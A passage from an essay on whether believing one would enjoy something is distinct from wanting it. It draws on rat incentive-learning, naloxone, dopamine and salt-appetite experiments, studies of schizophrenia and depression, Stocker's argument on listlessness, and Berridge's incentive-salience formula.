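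Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, list similar findings for rewards whose value depends on drugs, temperature or sexual state. They also cite evidence that food-deprived rat pups look for food only if they have previously eaten while deprived, and that the same is true of water. If so, even the connection between hunger and wanting food has to be learned.

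### The food flap

In Balleine's 1992 experiment, food arrived in a recess behind a hinged flap, so a rat had to press the lever and then push the flap open. How often rats opened the flap changed at once with their hunger, but how often they pressed the lever did not. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but did not open the flap, while rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Balleine and Dickinson saw the same pattern after illness, when rats opened the flap less whether or not they had tasted the sucrose again.

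This fits Dickinson's trip to the melon stall, where he walked there with a good appetite and lost it on seeing the fruit. It may also explain why the psychologist Robert Rescorla found in the early 1990s that one bout of illness made rats work less for the food paired with it, even though they had not tasted it again. His apparatus had no flap, so pressing the lever was the last thing the rat did before reaching the food. Given Rescorla's result, Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook, gives students too strong a rule about incentive learning when it states that motivational states influence instrumental behaviour only if the animal has had a chance to learn the value of the food in that state.

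Balleine and colleagues tested whether distance from the food was responsible. They removed the flap and trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Some rats pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and others did the reverse. After a single session with sucrose, eight rats fell ill immediately and eight fell ill six hours later. The next day, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as often. In a further experiment, all sixteen rats fell ill immediately, and half of them then received thirty small servings of sucrose. The servings reduced how often those rats performed the first action but had no further effect on the second.

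The difference has at least two possible explanations. Both actions may depend on a single memory of the food, with the later action tied to its most vivid features, such as the taste, and the earlier one to fainter features. Illness might spoil the vivid features immediately and the fainter ones only when the rat experiences them together. Alternatively, the two actions may depend on different processes. Things close to the food could excite the rat by association, and this excitement could rise and fall with its bodily state, whereas the earlier action would depend on a value that the rat has to learn.

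Balleine and colleagues cite evidence for two processes. A sound or light that has come to predict food increases the later action but not the earlier one. Damage to the shell of the nucleus accumbens removes the effect of such cues but leaves the rat sensitive to a loss in the food's value. Damage to the neighbouring core removes that sensitivity but leaves the effect of the cues. A single memory with vivid and faint parts would not predict this double dissociation.

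If there are two processes, the flap and the lever are evidence of different kinds of wanting. The pull that a rat feels at the flap resembles Berridge's "wanting", which can change instantly, as Robinson and Berridge found when they made rats crave salt. The first action in a chain is better evidence of a standing desire, because the rat performs it when the food is still some way off. But after very long training, rats press at the same rate whether or not the food has lost its value, and tasting it again makes no difference. Their pressing has become a habit and no longer shows what they want.

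### A belief about the lever and a desire for the sugar

Dickinson and Balleine think that a rat in these experiments acts for a reason, in roughly the sense that a person does. On their analysis, goal-directed action depends on a belief that the action causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome, which they call its incentive value. Experimenters can test for the belief by arranging that pressing no longer makes the food more likely, and for the desire by reducing the food's value. A rat that was acting on both should stop pressing in either case. According to Burton and Balleine, rodents, primates and some birds are extremely sensitive to both changes.

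The theory's use of "belief" does not require a rat to have anything like a sentence in its head. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that a theory built only from associations can capture the psychology of belief and desire. In such a theory, thinking of an action calls its outcome to mind, and the outcome's value then favours or discourages the action.

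In *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine add an account of where the value comes from. Suppose a lever delivers a pellet half the time, and a rat's tendency to press it is the chance of a pellet multiplied by the pellet's value.

1. The rat eats pellets while hungry and reacts to them with great pleasure, so it stores a value of 8 for pellets when hungry. Its tendency to press is 0.5 × 8 = 4.
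2. The experimenter lets it eat its fill. Its body has changed, but it has no stored value for pellets when full, so it falls back on 8 and still presses with a strength of 4.
3. It eats a pellet while full and hardly enjoys it. It stores a value of 2 for pellets when full.
4. The next time it meets the lever when full, its tendency to press is 0.5 × 2 = 1. When it is hungry again, it uses the 8.

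Pleasure is therefore the link between bodily need and desire. Hunger changes how much a rat enjoys the food when eating it, and this experience determines how much the rat will work for the food later. Burton and Balleine describe the link as an association between the look, smell and taste of the food and the emotional response that eating it provokes. *Preference vs Aversion* says it is easy to make the mistake of thinking that being hungry for a food is the same as desiring it, or directly produces that desire. If needs and desires are separate systems, experience of the food can explain why they usually agree. The arrangement also gives an animal some freedom from its needs. Dickinson and Balleine, quoted in *An Interface Problem*, write that goal-directed actions are "liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation".

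This is close to what happened to Michelle, who enjoyed saving a tree and then wanted to look after living things. It also suggests how something could become a reward for an animal, which Schroeder's theory does not explain. But Dickinson and Balleine's analysis includes a belief about the lever and none about liking. A rat can have both of the states the analysis requires, and act on them, without any belief about whether it enjoys sucrose.

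### Blocking the pleasure and blocking the value

If pleasure sets a food's value, preventing the food from becoming more pleasant should prevent it from becoming more valuable. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues tested this with naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors (*Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events*, 2009).

The experimenters trained rats that had gone only two hours without food to press one lever for access to a second lever that delivered sucrose. Presses on the first lever measured how much the rats sought the sucrose. The experimenters then kept half of the rats without food for 23 hours, infused either naloxone or an inactive solution into one part of each rat's brain, and gave each rat thirty free servings of sucrose. They recorded how fast the rats licked, since rats lick faster at sweeter solutions and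 lick speed behaves much like the facial reactions Berridge studied. The next day, when the drug had left their systems, the rats could press the levers for four minutes but received no sucrose.

Without naloxone, hungry rats licked faster than rats that were not hungry, and they pressed more the next day. Naloxone in the shell of the nucleus accumbens, or in the ventral pallidum, a structure connected to the accumbens, removed the increase in licking but not the increase in pressing. With naloxone in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning the value of rewards, hungry rats still licked faster, as if the sucrose tasted better, but the next day they pressed no more than rats that had not been hungry.

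The amygdala result is firmer because it comes from two sets of 26 rats, while the accumbens experiment had 16 rats and the ventral pallidum experiment 18. In the ventral pallidum experiment, the test of whether naloxone changed the effect of hunger on licking did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.09). The claim that hunger had no effect on licking under naloxone is also weakly supported, since the researchers calculated that it was only two to three times as probable as the alternative.

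Wassum and colleagues also found that the amygdala's opioid receptors matter for learning the sucrose's value but not for using it. Rats that had drunk the sucrose while hungry, without naloxone, and then received naloxone in the amygdala just before the test pressed as much as they otherwise would have. In another experiment, hungry rats with naloxone in the amygdala pressed normally while the lever delivered no sucrose. Once it did, they kept pressing normally for about 12 minutes, or some 24 rewards, and then slowed down. They seem to have started with the stored value and lowered it as they drank.

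The results from rats given naloxone in the accumbens are a problem for the idea that need increases desire by increasing pleasure. Hunger apparently didn't increase the pleasure these rats got from sucrose, yet they learned to work harder for it when they were hungry. Wassum and colleagues suggest that a third system may send separate signals to the regions responsible for palatability and for value. Pleasure and desire would then usually rise together because they have a common cause, and pleasure would not contribute to desire.

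Dickinson and Balleine's account could still be right if licking does not measure the relevant pleasure. Burton and Balleine take this view of the facial reactions, which they classify as reflexes of consumption, distinct from the emotional response that gives a food its value. But then the emotional response needs its own measure. If the only evidence of it is that the rat later works harder, no experiment could disprove the claim that it causes the rat to work harder.

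### Has the rat learned a fact or acquired a desire?

After drinking sucrose while thirsty, a rat will work for sucrose when it is thirsty again. It may have learned roughly that "this is good when I'm thirsty" and combined that belief with a lasting desire for pleasure, as in the instrumental account of Michelle. Or drinking may have changed how much the rat wants sucrose, without any belief about what it enjoys.

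The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict the same choices. Let *p* be the chance that pressing brings sucrose. In the first explanation, the rat's tendency to press is *p* × *e* × *w*, where *e* is how much pleasure it expects from sucrose in its present state and *w* is how much it wants pleasure. In the second, the tendency is *p* × *v*, where *v* is how much the rat wants sucrose in that state. If *w* stays fixed, any value of *e* can be matched by a *v* equal to *e* × *w*, so both explanations predict the same amount of pressing in every test described so far.

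Changing *w* would not settle which explanation is right. If a treatment made a rat care half as much about pleasure, the first explanation predicts that the rat would work half as hard for every food it enjoys. But the second explanation predicts the same result if the treatment halved each *v* separately.

Another approach is to look for knowledge that does not come from tasting. Beliefs can come from inference, so a rat with a belief about sucrose should sometimes be able to work out what sucrose would be like. The rats in these experiments seem to be bad at this. Dickinson and Dawson's rats knew the sugar solution well but did not infer that it would be good when they were thirsty. Balleine and Dickinson's rats fell ill after drinking sucrose but did not infer that they would no longer like it. These failures are evidence that rats don't have a rich set of beliefs about liking that they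 can reason with, though they may still have a simple belief that they acquire by tasting and never extend.

Evidence that a food's value is held in memory also does not settle whether the animal believes the food has become dull or simply wants it less, since either change would be stored in memory. Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, damaged the part of rats' cortex that deals with taste. The rats learned to press levers and pull chains normally. But after eating their fill of one food, they did not cut back on the action for that food as much as healthy rats did. This happened only when the test delivered no food, so they apparently had trouble remembering what the food was now worth.

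The rats with naloxone in the amygdala come closest to a case of belief without desire. They drank sucrose while hungry, seem to have enjoyed it more than usual, and did not come to want it more. On the first explanation, naloxone stopped them from learning how good it was, so they had no such knowledge to act on. On the second, they may have known how good it was but failed to acquire the desire. An experimenter could ask a human subject what they expected to enjoy, but with rats would need a sign of this other than how hard they worked for the sucrose. Their reactions to a cue that announced the sucrose may not be a suitable sign because, as with the flap, reactions close to the food can change without the rat having learned anything about how the food now tastes.

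## Knowing that one would enjoy something and not wanting it

People can say what they expect to enjoy, so it should be easier to find a person than a rat that has the belief and lacks the desire. But someone can enjoy a thing and fail to pursue it for several reasons. Suppose that Anna enjoys olives whenever somebody hands her one, and never gets any for herself. The chain from her pleasure to her buying a jar could break in four places:

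- Her pleasure does not produce a belief. She enjoys each olive but never concludes that she likes olives.
- Her belief does not produce a desire. She knows that she would enjoy a jar of olives and does not want one.
- Another desire outweighs her desire for olives. She wants them but is saving up for skates.
- Her desire does not produce action, because the effort seems too great. She wants olives, but the shop is at the top of a steep hill.

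To show that Anna can learn that she likes olives without coming to want them, we need a case in which she believes she would enjoy them but doesn't want them. One test is to put a free bowl of olives beside her when she has nothing else to do. If she starts eating, she probably wanted olives all along, and the price or the hill had put her off. If she ignores the bowl, sincerely says she would enjoy an olive, and does enjoy one when somebody gives it to her, then her belief is true and she seems not to want olives.

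### Rats that enjoy sugar and do not seek it

*What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reports experiments that count against a proposal the neuroscientist Roy Wise made and later withdrew, that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. According to the proposal, an animal without dopamine would stop seeking food because it no longer enjoyed it.

The researchers injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons, and 10 others with an inactive solution. Rats with severe damage of this kind will starve even with food in reach, so the researchers fed them through a tube into the stomach. They analysed only the 12 rats that ate nothing by themselves throughout the tests, because they wanted to know whether "liking" survives when "wanting" has gone. On average, these rats had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74 per cent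 in the nucleus accumbens, two regions that normally receive it. Three had lost about 99 per cent or more in both.

The researchers ran sugar solution into the rats' mouths through a fine tube and filmed their faces. The depleted rats made about as many favourable tongue and paw movements as healthy rats. They also reacted more favourably to strong sugar solution than to weak, and with dislike to bitter quinine.

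An experiment by Berridge and Robinson suggests that these movements were not just reflexes. Rats still react to tastes when their brainstem has lost contact with the forebrain, so the depleted rats might have kept reacting even if the toxin had left their forebrain unable to enjoy anything. But rats with a disconnected brainstem cannot learn to find a taste disgusting. Three times, Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the depleted rats a new sweet drink and then made them ill. When these rats next tasted the drink, they showed as much disgust as healthy rats given the same treatment, although one of the three most depleted rats also kept making favourable movements. Taste reactions can also reveal a loss of pleasure. Rats with damage to the ventral pallidum stop eating too, but they react to sugar with disgust.

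Paralysis is a poor explanation for why the depleted rats did not eat, because they can walk, chew and swallow, and they groom themselves with tongue and forepaw movements similar to those used in eating. Berridge and Robinson accept that dopamine loss impairs movement, but they doubt that this is the whole explanation.

The experiments are therefore good evidence of liking without pursuit, but not evidence about belief. Berridge and Robinson distinguish several meanings of "expecting a reward". One is a learned association between two events, and another is an emotional reaction that the association produces. The depleted rats had both, since the drink came to disgust them. A third is an explicit idea of an absent reward and of how good it would be. This is the nearest thing to a belief about liking, and the experiments did not test for it, because the rats only reacted to tastes already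 in their mouths. Psychologists normally test for such an idea by outcome revaluation, which cannot be used with a rat that will not work for food.

A dopamine-depleted rat may starve because it has no idea that sugar would be good, because it has the idea but not the desire, or because it has the desire but cannot act on it, like a Parkinson's patient who cannot get out of her chair. A rival desire is unlikely to make an animal starve. Berridge and Robinson think the rats have lost incentive salience, which is not necessarily the same as losing a standing desire.

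### Pleasure and motivation in schizophrenia

Many people with schizophrenia do little that they might enjoy. Yet Strauss (2013) points out in *The Emotion Paradox of Anhedonia in Schizophrenia* that when patients encounter pleasant things in a laboratory, they report about as much pleasure as healthy people do. This seems at odds with clinicians' long-standing explanation that patients do little because they have anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure.

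In an experiment described in *Reward Processing in Schizophrenia* (Gold, Waltz and colleagues, 2008), 41 patients and 31 healthy volunteers gave very similar ratings to 42 slides of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. But on questionnaires that ask whether statements such as "The beauty of a sunset is greatly overrated" are true, patients regularly report less pleasure than healthy people.

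Someone looking at a sunset can report what she feels, but someone filling in a questionnaire has to remember or imagine one, and if she can't, she may fall back on a general opinion about herself. Gold and colleagues suggest that patients have trouble forming an idea of how good something is and keeping it in mind. If the questionnaires measure what patients believe, then many patients feel pleasure without coming to believe that they enjoy things. Their lack of motivation would then not be evidence that people can believe they would enjoy something without wanting it, because these patients would lack the belief too.

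A study of a live conversation provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *Emotional response in schizophrenia to the "36 questions that lead to love"*, people with schizophrenia predicted and felt about as much positive emotion as people without it. Yet the healthy participants judged the conversation a more positive experience overall. The difference was 0.75 standard deviations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.28 to 1.76, so there may have been no difference. The researchers suggest that some people believe they do not enjoy socialising, and that this belief leads them to judge a pleasant conversation less positively. Such a belief could persist through many pleasant conversations if people tend to forget the ones that contradict it.

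Low expectations seem to be only a small part of the problem. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transdiagnostic Comparison of Anticipated Hedonic Deficits*, combined 20 studies of how much people expected to enjoy future events. The 761 participants who had schizophrenia, or similar traits without a diagnosis, expected 0.22 standard deviations less pleasure than the 703 controls. If the answers in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 41 per cent of the first group would still expect more pleasure than the average control, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The gap was larger for social events.

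Other evidence on expectations is hard to use because researchers have often measured the pleasure that people feel while imagining an event, not the pleasure that they expect to feel during it. Gao and colleagues separate the two, and only the expectation is a belief about liking. On Smithies's theory, being disposed to enjoy imagining a thing is a way of desiring it, so a patient who gets no pleasure from the thought of a party might believe that she would enjoy it and still not want to go. *The cognitive model of negative symptoms*, a 2025 meta-analysis, criticises most studies of beliefs about pleasure for using a questionnaire that measures the pleasure of looking forward. It found only five studies of low expectations themselves, and their link to the severity of symptoms such as loss of motivation was tenuous.

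If most patients do expect to enjoy things, the difficulty may lie in turning that expectation into wanting. In the picture experiment, Gold and colleagues also asked participants to press buttons rapidly to show whether they wanted to see each slide again. In another condition, participants pressed to keep a slide on the screen for longer or shorter. In both conditions, patients' pressing differed less between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant slides than healthy people's did, and it followed their own ratings less closely. The groups differed most when the slide was no longer in view.

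This comes closer to belief without desire than any of the findings in rats. A patient who has just rated a picture as pleasant presumably believes she enjoyed it, and pressing a button takes little effort. But the patients' ratings still had some influence on what they did, so at most their beliefs produced weaker desires than usual. Even that is uncertain, because if the patients were distracted, or pressed erratically for some other reason, their pressing would match their ratings less well even if their desires were normal. The match was also weaker in patients with poorer working memory, which suggests some of them lost track of how good the picture had been.

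Gold and colleagues describe two further experiments suggesting that patients have not lost interest in rewards generally. When offered choices such as $36 today or $80 in 59 days, patients were more likely than healthy people to take the smaller sum. When choosing between gambles, they gave possible winnings as much weight as healthy people did but gave less weight to possible losses. In both experiments, patients with better memory made choices more like those of healthy people. These results fit better with difficulty comparing several features of a choice than with an absence of desire.

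The patients in Gold and colleagues' experiments were also taking antipsychotic medication. Drugs such as haloperidol block dopamine receptors, so the treatment could have weakened the connection between what patients enjoyed and what they did.

The evidence is also mixed on whether patients' enjoyment is normal. *Psychological Dimensions Relevant to Motivation and Pleasure in Schizophrenia*, a review, concludes that patients report as much positive feeling as other people in daily life, although they do fewer pleasant things. But *Increased cortical structural covariance correlates with anhedonia in schizophrenia* found that patients got less pleasure from both present and anticipated experiences, and cites a meta-analysis with the same result. Gao and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, by Abel and colleagues (2023), in which the gap in pleasure between patients and healthy people was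 larger when researchers questioned them during everyday life than in laboratory tests. Looking at a pleasant picture in a laboratory may not be much like going to a party. If patients enjoy parties less than other people do, staying at home is partly a reasonable response.

### Effort in depression

Depressed people often lose interest in things they used to enjoy. Someone who knows that she loves swimming but no longer wants to swim may also no longer believe that she would enjoy a swim today. If so, she lacks both the belief and the desire, although she seems at first to lack only the desire. Gao and colleagues' meta-analysis also covers 11 studies of depression, which compared 601 people who were depressed or had many depressive symptoms with 561 controls. The depressed group expected more displeasure from future events than the controls did. They also expected less pleasure, by 0.62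 standard deviations, or 0.50 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished.

It is unclear whether these gloomy expectations are accurate. Strauss contrasts depression with schizophrenia, because many depressed people do seem to get less pleasure from things. *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* (Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies in which depressed people's pleasure in the moment, including in sweet tastes, was relatively normal. If a depressed woman would enjoy the swim, her pleasure is failing to produce the belief that she would enjoy it. If she would not, her expectation is accurate, and no step between pleasure and action has failed.

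Valton and colleagues measured how willing depressed people are to work for a reward. They tested 41 people with current depression, 46 who had recovered, 36 healthy people with a depressed parent, sibling or child, and 57 healthy people with no such relative. Nobody was taking medication. On each of 80 trials, participants saw a tree with 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples and a mark showing how hard they would have to squeeze a handgrip to win them, from 20 to 80 per cent of their maximum strength. They could accept or refuse the offer.

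The depressed and recovered participants together accepted fewer offers than the other participants, by 0.38 standard deviations. Much of this difference arose because the relatives of depressed people were especially willing to accept offers. Valton and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the currently depressed group and the healthy people without a depressed relative.

They then asked why people refused. In the mathematical model that best fitted the choices, a person's tendency to accept is roughly

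general readiness + value of the apples − cost of the squeeze.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the apples add 4 to a person's total and the effort of the squeeze subtracts 5. If her general readiness adds 2, the total is 1 and she accepts. If it adds 0, the total is −1 and she refuses, even though she values the apples just as much and minds the squeeze no more. If depressed people cared less about apples, the gap between them and other people should grow as the number of apples rises. If effort deterred them more, the gap should grow as the squeeze gets harder. Valton and colleagues had predicted both patterns but found neither. The depressed and recovered groups differed from the others only in general readiness, by 0.39 standard deviations when pooled.

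An earlier study by Treadway and colleagues found that depressed people responded less to the size of a reward. But participants in that study chose between an easy task for little money and a hard task for more, so someone who avoided the hard task could have been indifferent to the money or averse to the work. Valton and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it varied reward and effort separately. It suggests that depressed people still want the reward but are less likely to act on that desire, and not because each unit of effort puts them off more. Valton and colleagues suggest that depressed people may lack confidence that they can manage the squeeze, although everyone usually succeeded. They also acknowledge that the reluctance may not be specific to effort, since every choice involved some.

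The result may not extend to other conditions. Valton and colleagues cite a study using the same task, in which people with schizophrenia that had not responded to treatment were less willing to squeeze and less sensitive to the number of apples. That looks more like weakened desire. However, people don't particularly enjoy winning apples on a screen, and neither study asked participants how much they expected to enjoy it.

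### Listlessness

These experiments compare groups, and a group's average can hide a person who believes she would enjoy something but has no desire for it at all. The philosopher Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that something like this happens. He was opposing the view that people always want, at least to some extent, what they believe to be good. He argued that tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can take away a person's desire for something good even though she still sees clearly that it is good. This could not happen if believing something good were the same as desiring it, or guaranteed the desire.

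Stocker's argument needs a small change before it applies to pleasure, because people think many things are good that they do not expect to enjoy, such as visiting a dying uncle. Suppose Anna is listless for a month. She believes she would enjoy an evening swim, and she is right, because she has a lovely time whenever a friend persuades her to go. But the thought of swimming does not appeal to her, and she never goes by herself.

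One reply is that Anna still wants to swim, but too weakly to overcome her lethargy. Valton and colleagues' experiment gives this reply some support, since their depressed participants seemed to value rewards as much as anyone but were less ready to act. Anna might also say that she wishes she could be bothered to go, but this could express a wish to have the desire, which someone might have precisely because they lack it.

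A defender of the reply can always say that Anna's desire is too weak to notice. But if a desire is a disposition to act, even a weak one should affect what she does when nothing opposes it. Suppose Anna can walk home by either of two equally easy routes, and she knows that a friend waiting on one of them will take her swimming. If she tends to choose that route, she has some desire to swim, but if she chooses at random, it is hard to see how she has any. The test is imperfect, because the prospect of meeting the friend might create a desire to swim or give her another reason to choose the route. But it could provide evidence against the claim that she has a weak desire.

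Another reply is that Anna no longer believes she would enjoy swimming tonight. She remembers that she used to enjoy it, and she may still say she loves it. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this is true of many depressed people. It cannot be true of Anna as described, but a researcher could check real cases by asking about tonight's swim instead of swimming in general.

Some philosophers, including Michael Smith, accept that depression can remove a person's motivation to do what they judge right while leaving the judgment intact, but they consider the person irrational. Judging Anna irrational in the same way would support Stocker, because it would grant that someone can believe they would enjoy something and feel no desire for it.

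Anna's listless month would be a case of true belief about liking without desire if she expected to enjoy tonight's swim and still chose her route at random. The experiments have not found such a person. Wassum and colleagues' rats with naloxone in the amygdala and Berridge and Robinson's rats without dopamine can't be counted as examples, because nobody knows what they believed. Many patients who say that they get little pleasure from life lack the belief, and Valton and colleagues' depressed participants apparently kept the desire. The patients who rated pictures as pleasant but did less to see them again come closest, but they show at most that the belief can influence desire less than usual. Stocker's case remains the best reason to think that the desire can disappear completely, although it is a description that readers may recognise rather than a measurement.

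## Wanting what one does not expect to enjoy

Stocker's listless people expect to enjoy something but do not want it. In the opposite case, Anna expects no pleasure from the olives on the bar but still feels drawn to them. If she remembers every olive she has eaten and disliked them all, no forgotten pleasure can explain the attraction.

Berridge explains cases like this by incentive salience. On his theory, the pull of a cue depends on what the animal has learned, for example that a certain smell comes before food, and on the state of its body and brain when it meets the cue, including how readily its dopamine system responds. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the theory to two psychologists. In the 1970s, Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that bodily needs affect cues much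 as they affect rewards, so that the smell of food, like food itself, is more attractive to a hungry animal.

If the brain combines learning and bodily state afresh each time an animal encounters a cue, then how strongly the cue attracts the animal can change as soon as its bodily state does, with no new learning. Ordinary hunger is a poor test of this, because a hungry rat that rushes towards a cue for food may remember enjoying food when it was hungry before. A better test would use a bodily state the animal has never been in and a cue for something it has always disliked.

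### A lever that announced disgusting salt

Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they are not used to being short of it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) describe an experiment on 12 rats, each with a fine tube that delivered liquid into its mouth. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, Berridge's colleague in the work on addiction.) A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and the rat then received a squirt of water three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared.

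After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the signals the brain receives when the body lacks sodium. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts. The rats approached the salt lever as soon as it first appeared, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs had not just made them restless or more attracted to levers in general.

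The rats tasted the salt water again only after this test. They made about 40 times as many favourable tongue and paw movements as on any earlier day, and less than half as many movements of disgust. But tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive than it had already become. Five days later, when the rats had recovered from the shortage, the lever had lost most of its attraction, although they had not tasted the very strong solution since the test day. This result is less conclusive than the first, because the rats had been drinking a weaker salt solution in the meantime and could have learned from it that salt was losing its appeal.

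In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after they have been active. The lever and the sodium shortage together raised Fos in the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons. The shortage alone produced no significant increase there, according to Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*. This fits the idea that the pull arises when cue and bodily state coincide, though the evidence comes from only 21 rats in four groups. It is less clear whether dopamine is necessary. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite, which somewhat surprised the researchers. The pull of a cue for salt may still depend on dopamine even if the appetite for salt does not.

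The experiment separates wanting from the memory of having enjoyed something, but not from liking, because the rats enjoyed the salt when they got it. It is less clear whether they expected to enjoy it. More than 80 per cent of them made favourable mouth movements while the lever was out, before they had tasted any salt in their new state. If those movements reflect an expectation of pleasure, the rats wanted something they expected to enjoy, and were unusual only in having no experience on which to base that expectation.

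### A formula for the pull

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned the theory into a formula. They started from a standard model of learning, in which each cue has a learned value that rises or falls a little whenever the outcome is better or worse than predicted. In that model, the salt lever would stay repulsive until the rats had tasted the salt again and found it good. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a factor for the animal's present state, κ (kappa). It equals 1 when the state is the same as during training. It is greater than 1 when a need or a drug makes the reward more attractive, and between 0 and 1 when the animal has had enough. The pull of a cue is then either

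κ × *r* + γ × *V*

or

(*r* + log κ) + γ × *V*,

where *r* is the learned value of the reward that the cue announces, *V* is the learned value of whatever comes after that, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts what comes later. The first version is for cases in which a need only strengthens or weakens an attraction, and the second is for cases in which it turns repulsion into attraction.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second version with a learned value of −1.3 for a very salty taste. If nothing else follows the salt, *V* is 0, and natural logarithms give these results:

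| κ | log κ | Learned value | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −1.3 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 1.39 | −1.3 | +0.09 |
| 5 | 1.61 | −1.3 | +0.31 |

The rat has learned the same thing about the salt in every row, but the lever attracts it once κ exceeds about 3.7. In Berridge and Aldridge's terms, decision utility has risen while remembered and predicted utility have not. The first version gives a similar result for something pleasant. If a drug has a learned value of 1.3 and κ is 2, the pull of its cue is 2.6, although the user predicts no more pleasure than before.

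Multiplying a reward's value by a positive κ cannot turn repulsion into attraction. A negative κ could, but it would also reverse the order of similar rewards. In an invented example, three salt solutions from mild to strong have values of −0.5, −1 and −1.3. Multiplying by −1 would make the strongest solution the most attractive. Adding 1.6 instead gives 1.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the mildest is still the best. Zhang and colleagues think this is more realistic.

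In both versions, κ affects only the reward immediately ahead. Suppose one cue is followed by a second, and the second by sugar worth 1. If γ is 0.9 and κ is 1, the first cue has a pull of 0.9 and the second a pull of 1. If amphetamine raises κ to 2, the pull of the second cue doubles, but the first stays at 0.9 because no reward comes immediately after it for κ to multiply. Zhang and colleagues recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum of rats that had learned such a sequence. Amphetamine increased the neurons' response to the second cue, but not to the first cue or to the sugar itself. The lasting effects of earlier heavy doses did the same. The formula predicts this if the firing of these neurons measures "wanting". The rats' behaviour gives that assumption some support, since they poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second cue than during the first.

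Berridge helped to devise the formula, but he and Dayan later acknowledged that it describes the change in the rats without explaining it. Researchers choose κ to fit the behaviour, so the formula could have fitted rats that ignored the salt lever equally well. The brain also cannot apply κ correctly if it has stored only a value. A rat whose only memory of the lever was "−1.3" could not tell that a sodium shortage should change the value of this lever and not of some other unpleasant one. It must have learned that the lever predicts a salty taste in particular. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a model that may leave researchers less freedom, because it includes a measure of how far the body is from its proper balance.

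### Why these rats did not have to taste the salt first

Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats did not favour the action that had earned sugar solution unless they had drunk the solution while thirsty. Robinson and Berridge's rats needed no such experience with salt. But Robinson and Berridge cite other studies in which rats with a new salt appetite failed to perform actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it in that state, so salt may not be a special case.

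Dayan and Berridge explain the difference by distinguishing Pavlovian responses from instrumental actions. A cue elicits a Pavlovian response directly, whatever the response achieves. The rats gained nothing by gnawing the lever, which was not salty and had never delivered salt when pressed. Dayan and Berridge propose that the lever activated an idea of saltiness, and that the brain then evaluated saltiness according to the body's present need. An animal performs an instrumental action, however, because of what it expects the action to bring about. When a rat chooses such an action, it may rely on its memory of how good the outcome was, and this memory is out of date until the rat tastes the outcome again.

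Drugs that block dopamine receptors weaken the pull of cues but leave incentive learning intact, which is some evidence for two processes. Dayan and Berridge also cite an experiment in which rats without a neocortex still responded appropriately to what they had learned about salt the first time they were short of it. The Pavlovian evaluation may therefore need very little resembling reasoning.

They also consider an earlier proposal by Daw, Niv and Dayan that both kinds of behaviour draw on the same knowledge. A rat in a new bodily state can work out the new value of a food, but it is unsure of the answer, so it follows an old habit. Tasting the food removes the doubt. A Pavlovian response may involve less doubt to begin with, because the rat does not also have to judge whether an action will produce the food.

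According to another proposal, the key factor is how soon the outcome will arrive. When a salty taste is imminent, the brain predicts it through bodily responses, for instance by preparing to salivate. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to this prediction favourably or unfavourably, depending on what the body needs, even if the need is new. These predictions fade when the outcome is more than a few seconds or a few steps away. A rat that must press a lever and then fetch its food therefore has to rely on a more general estimate of how good the plan is, which it learns only from experience.

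These explanations predict different results for a rat that is short of sodium for the first time. Suppose pressing a lever squirts salt water straight into its mouth. If instrumental actions depend on remembered value, the rat should not press more until it has tasted the salt again. If nearness is what matters, it should start pressing more right away. On Daw, Niv and Dayan's proposal, the result depends on training, since a rat that has not yet formed a habit has less need to taste the salt again first. Now suppose the salt arrives a minute after the lever has disappeared. If nearness matters, the lever should attract the rat much less than it did in the original experiment. Under the Pavlovian explanation, it could be just as attractive, although Dayan and Berridge leave open whether this kind of evaluation can work across a delay.

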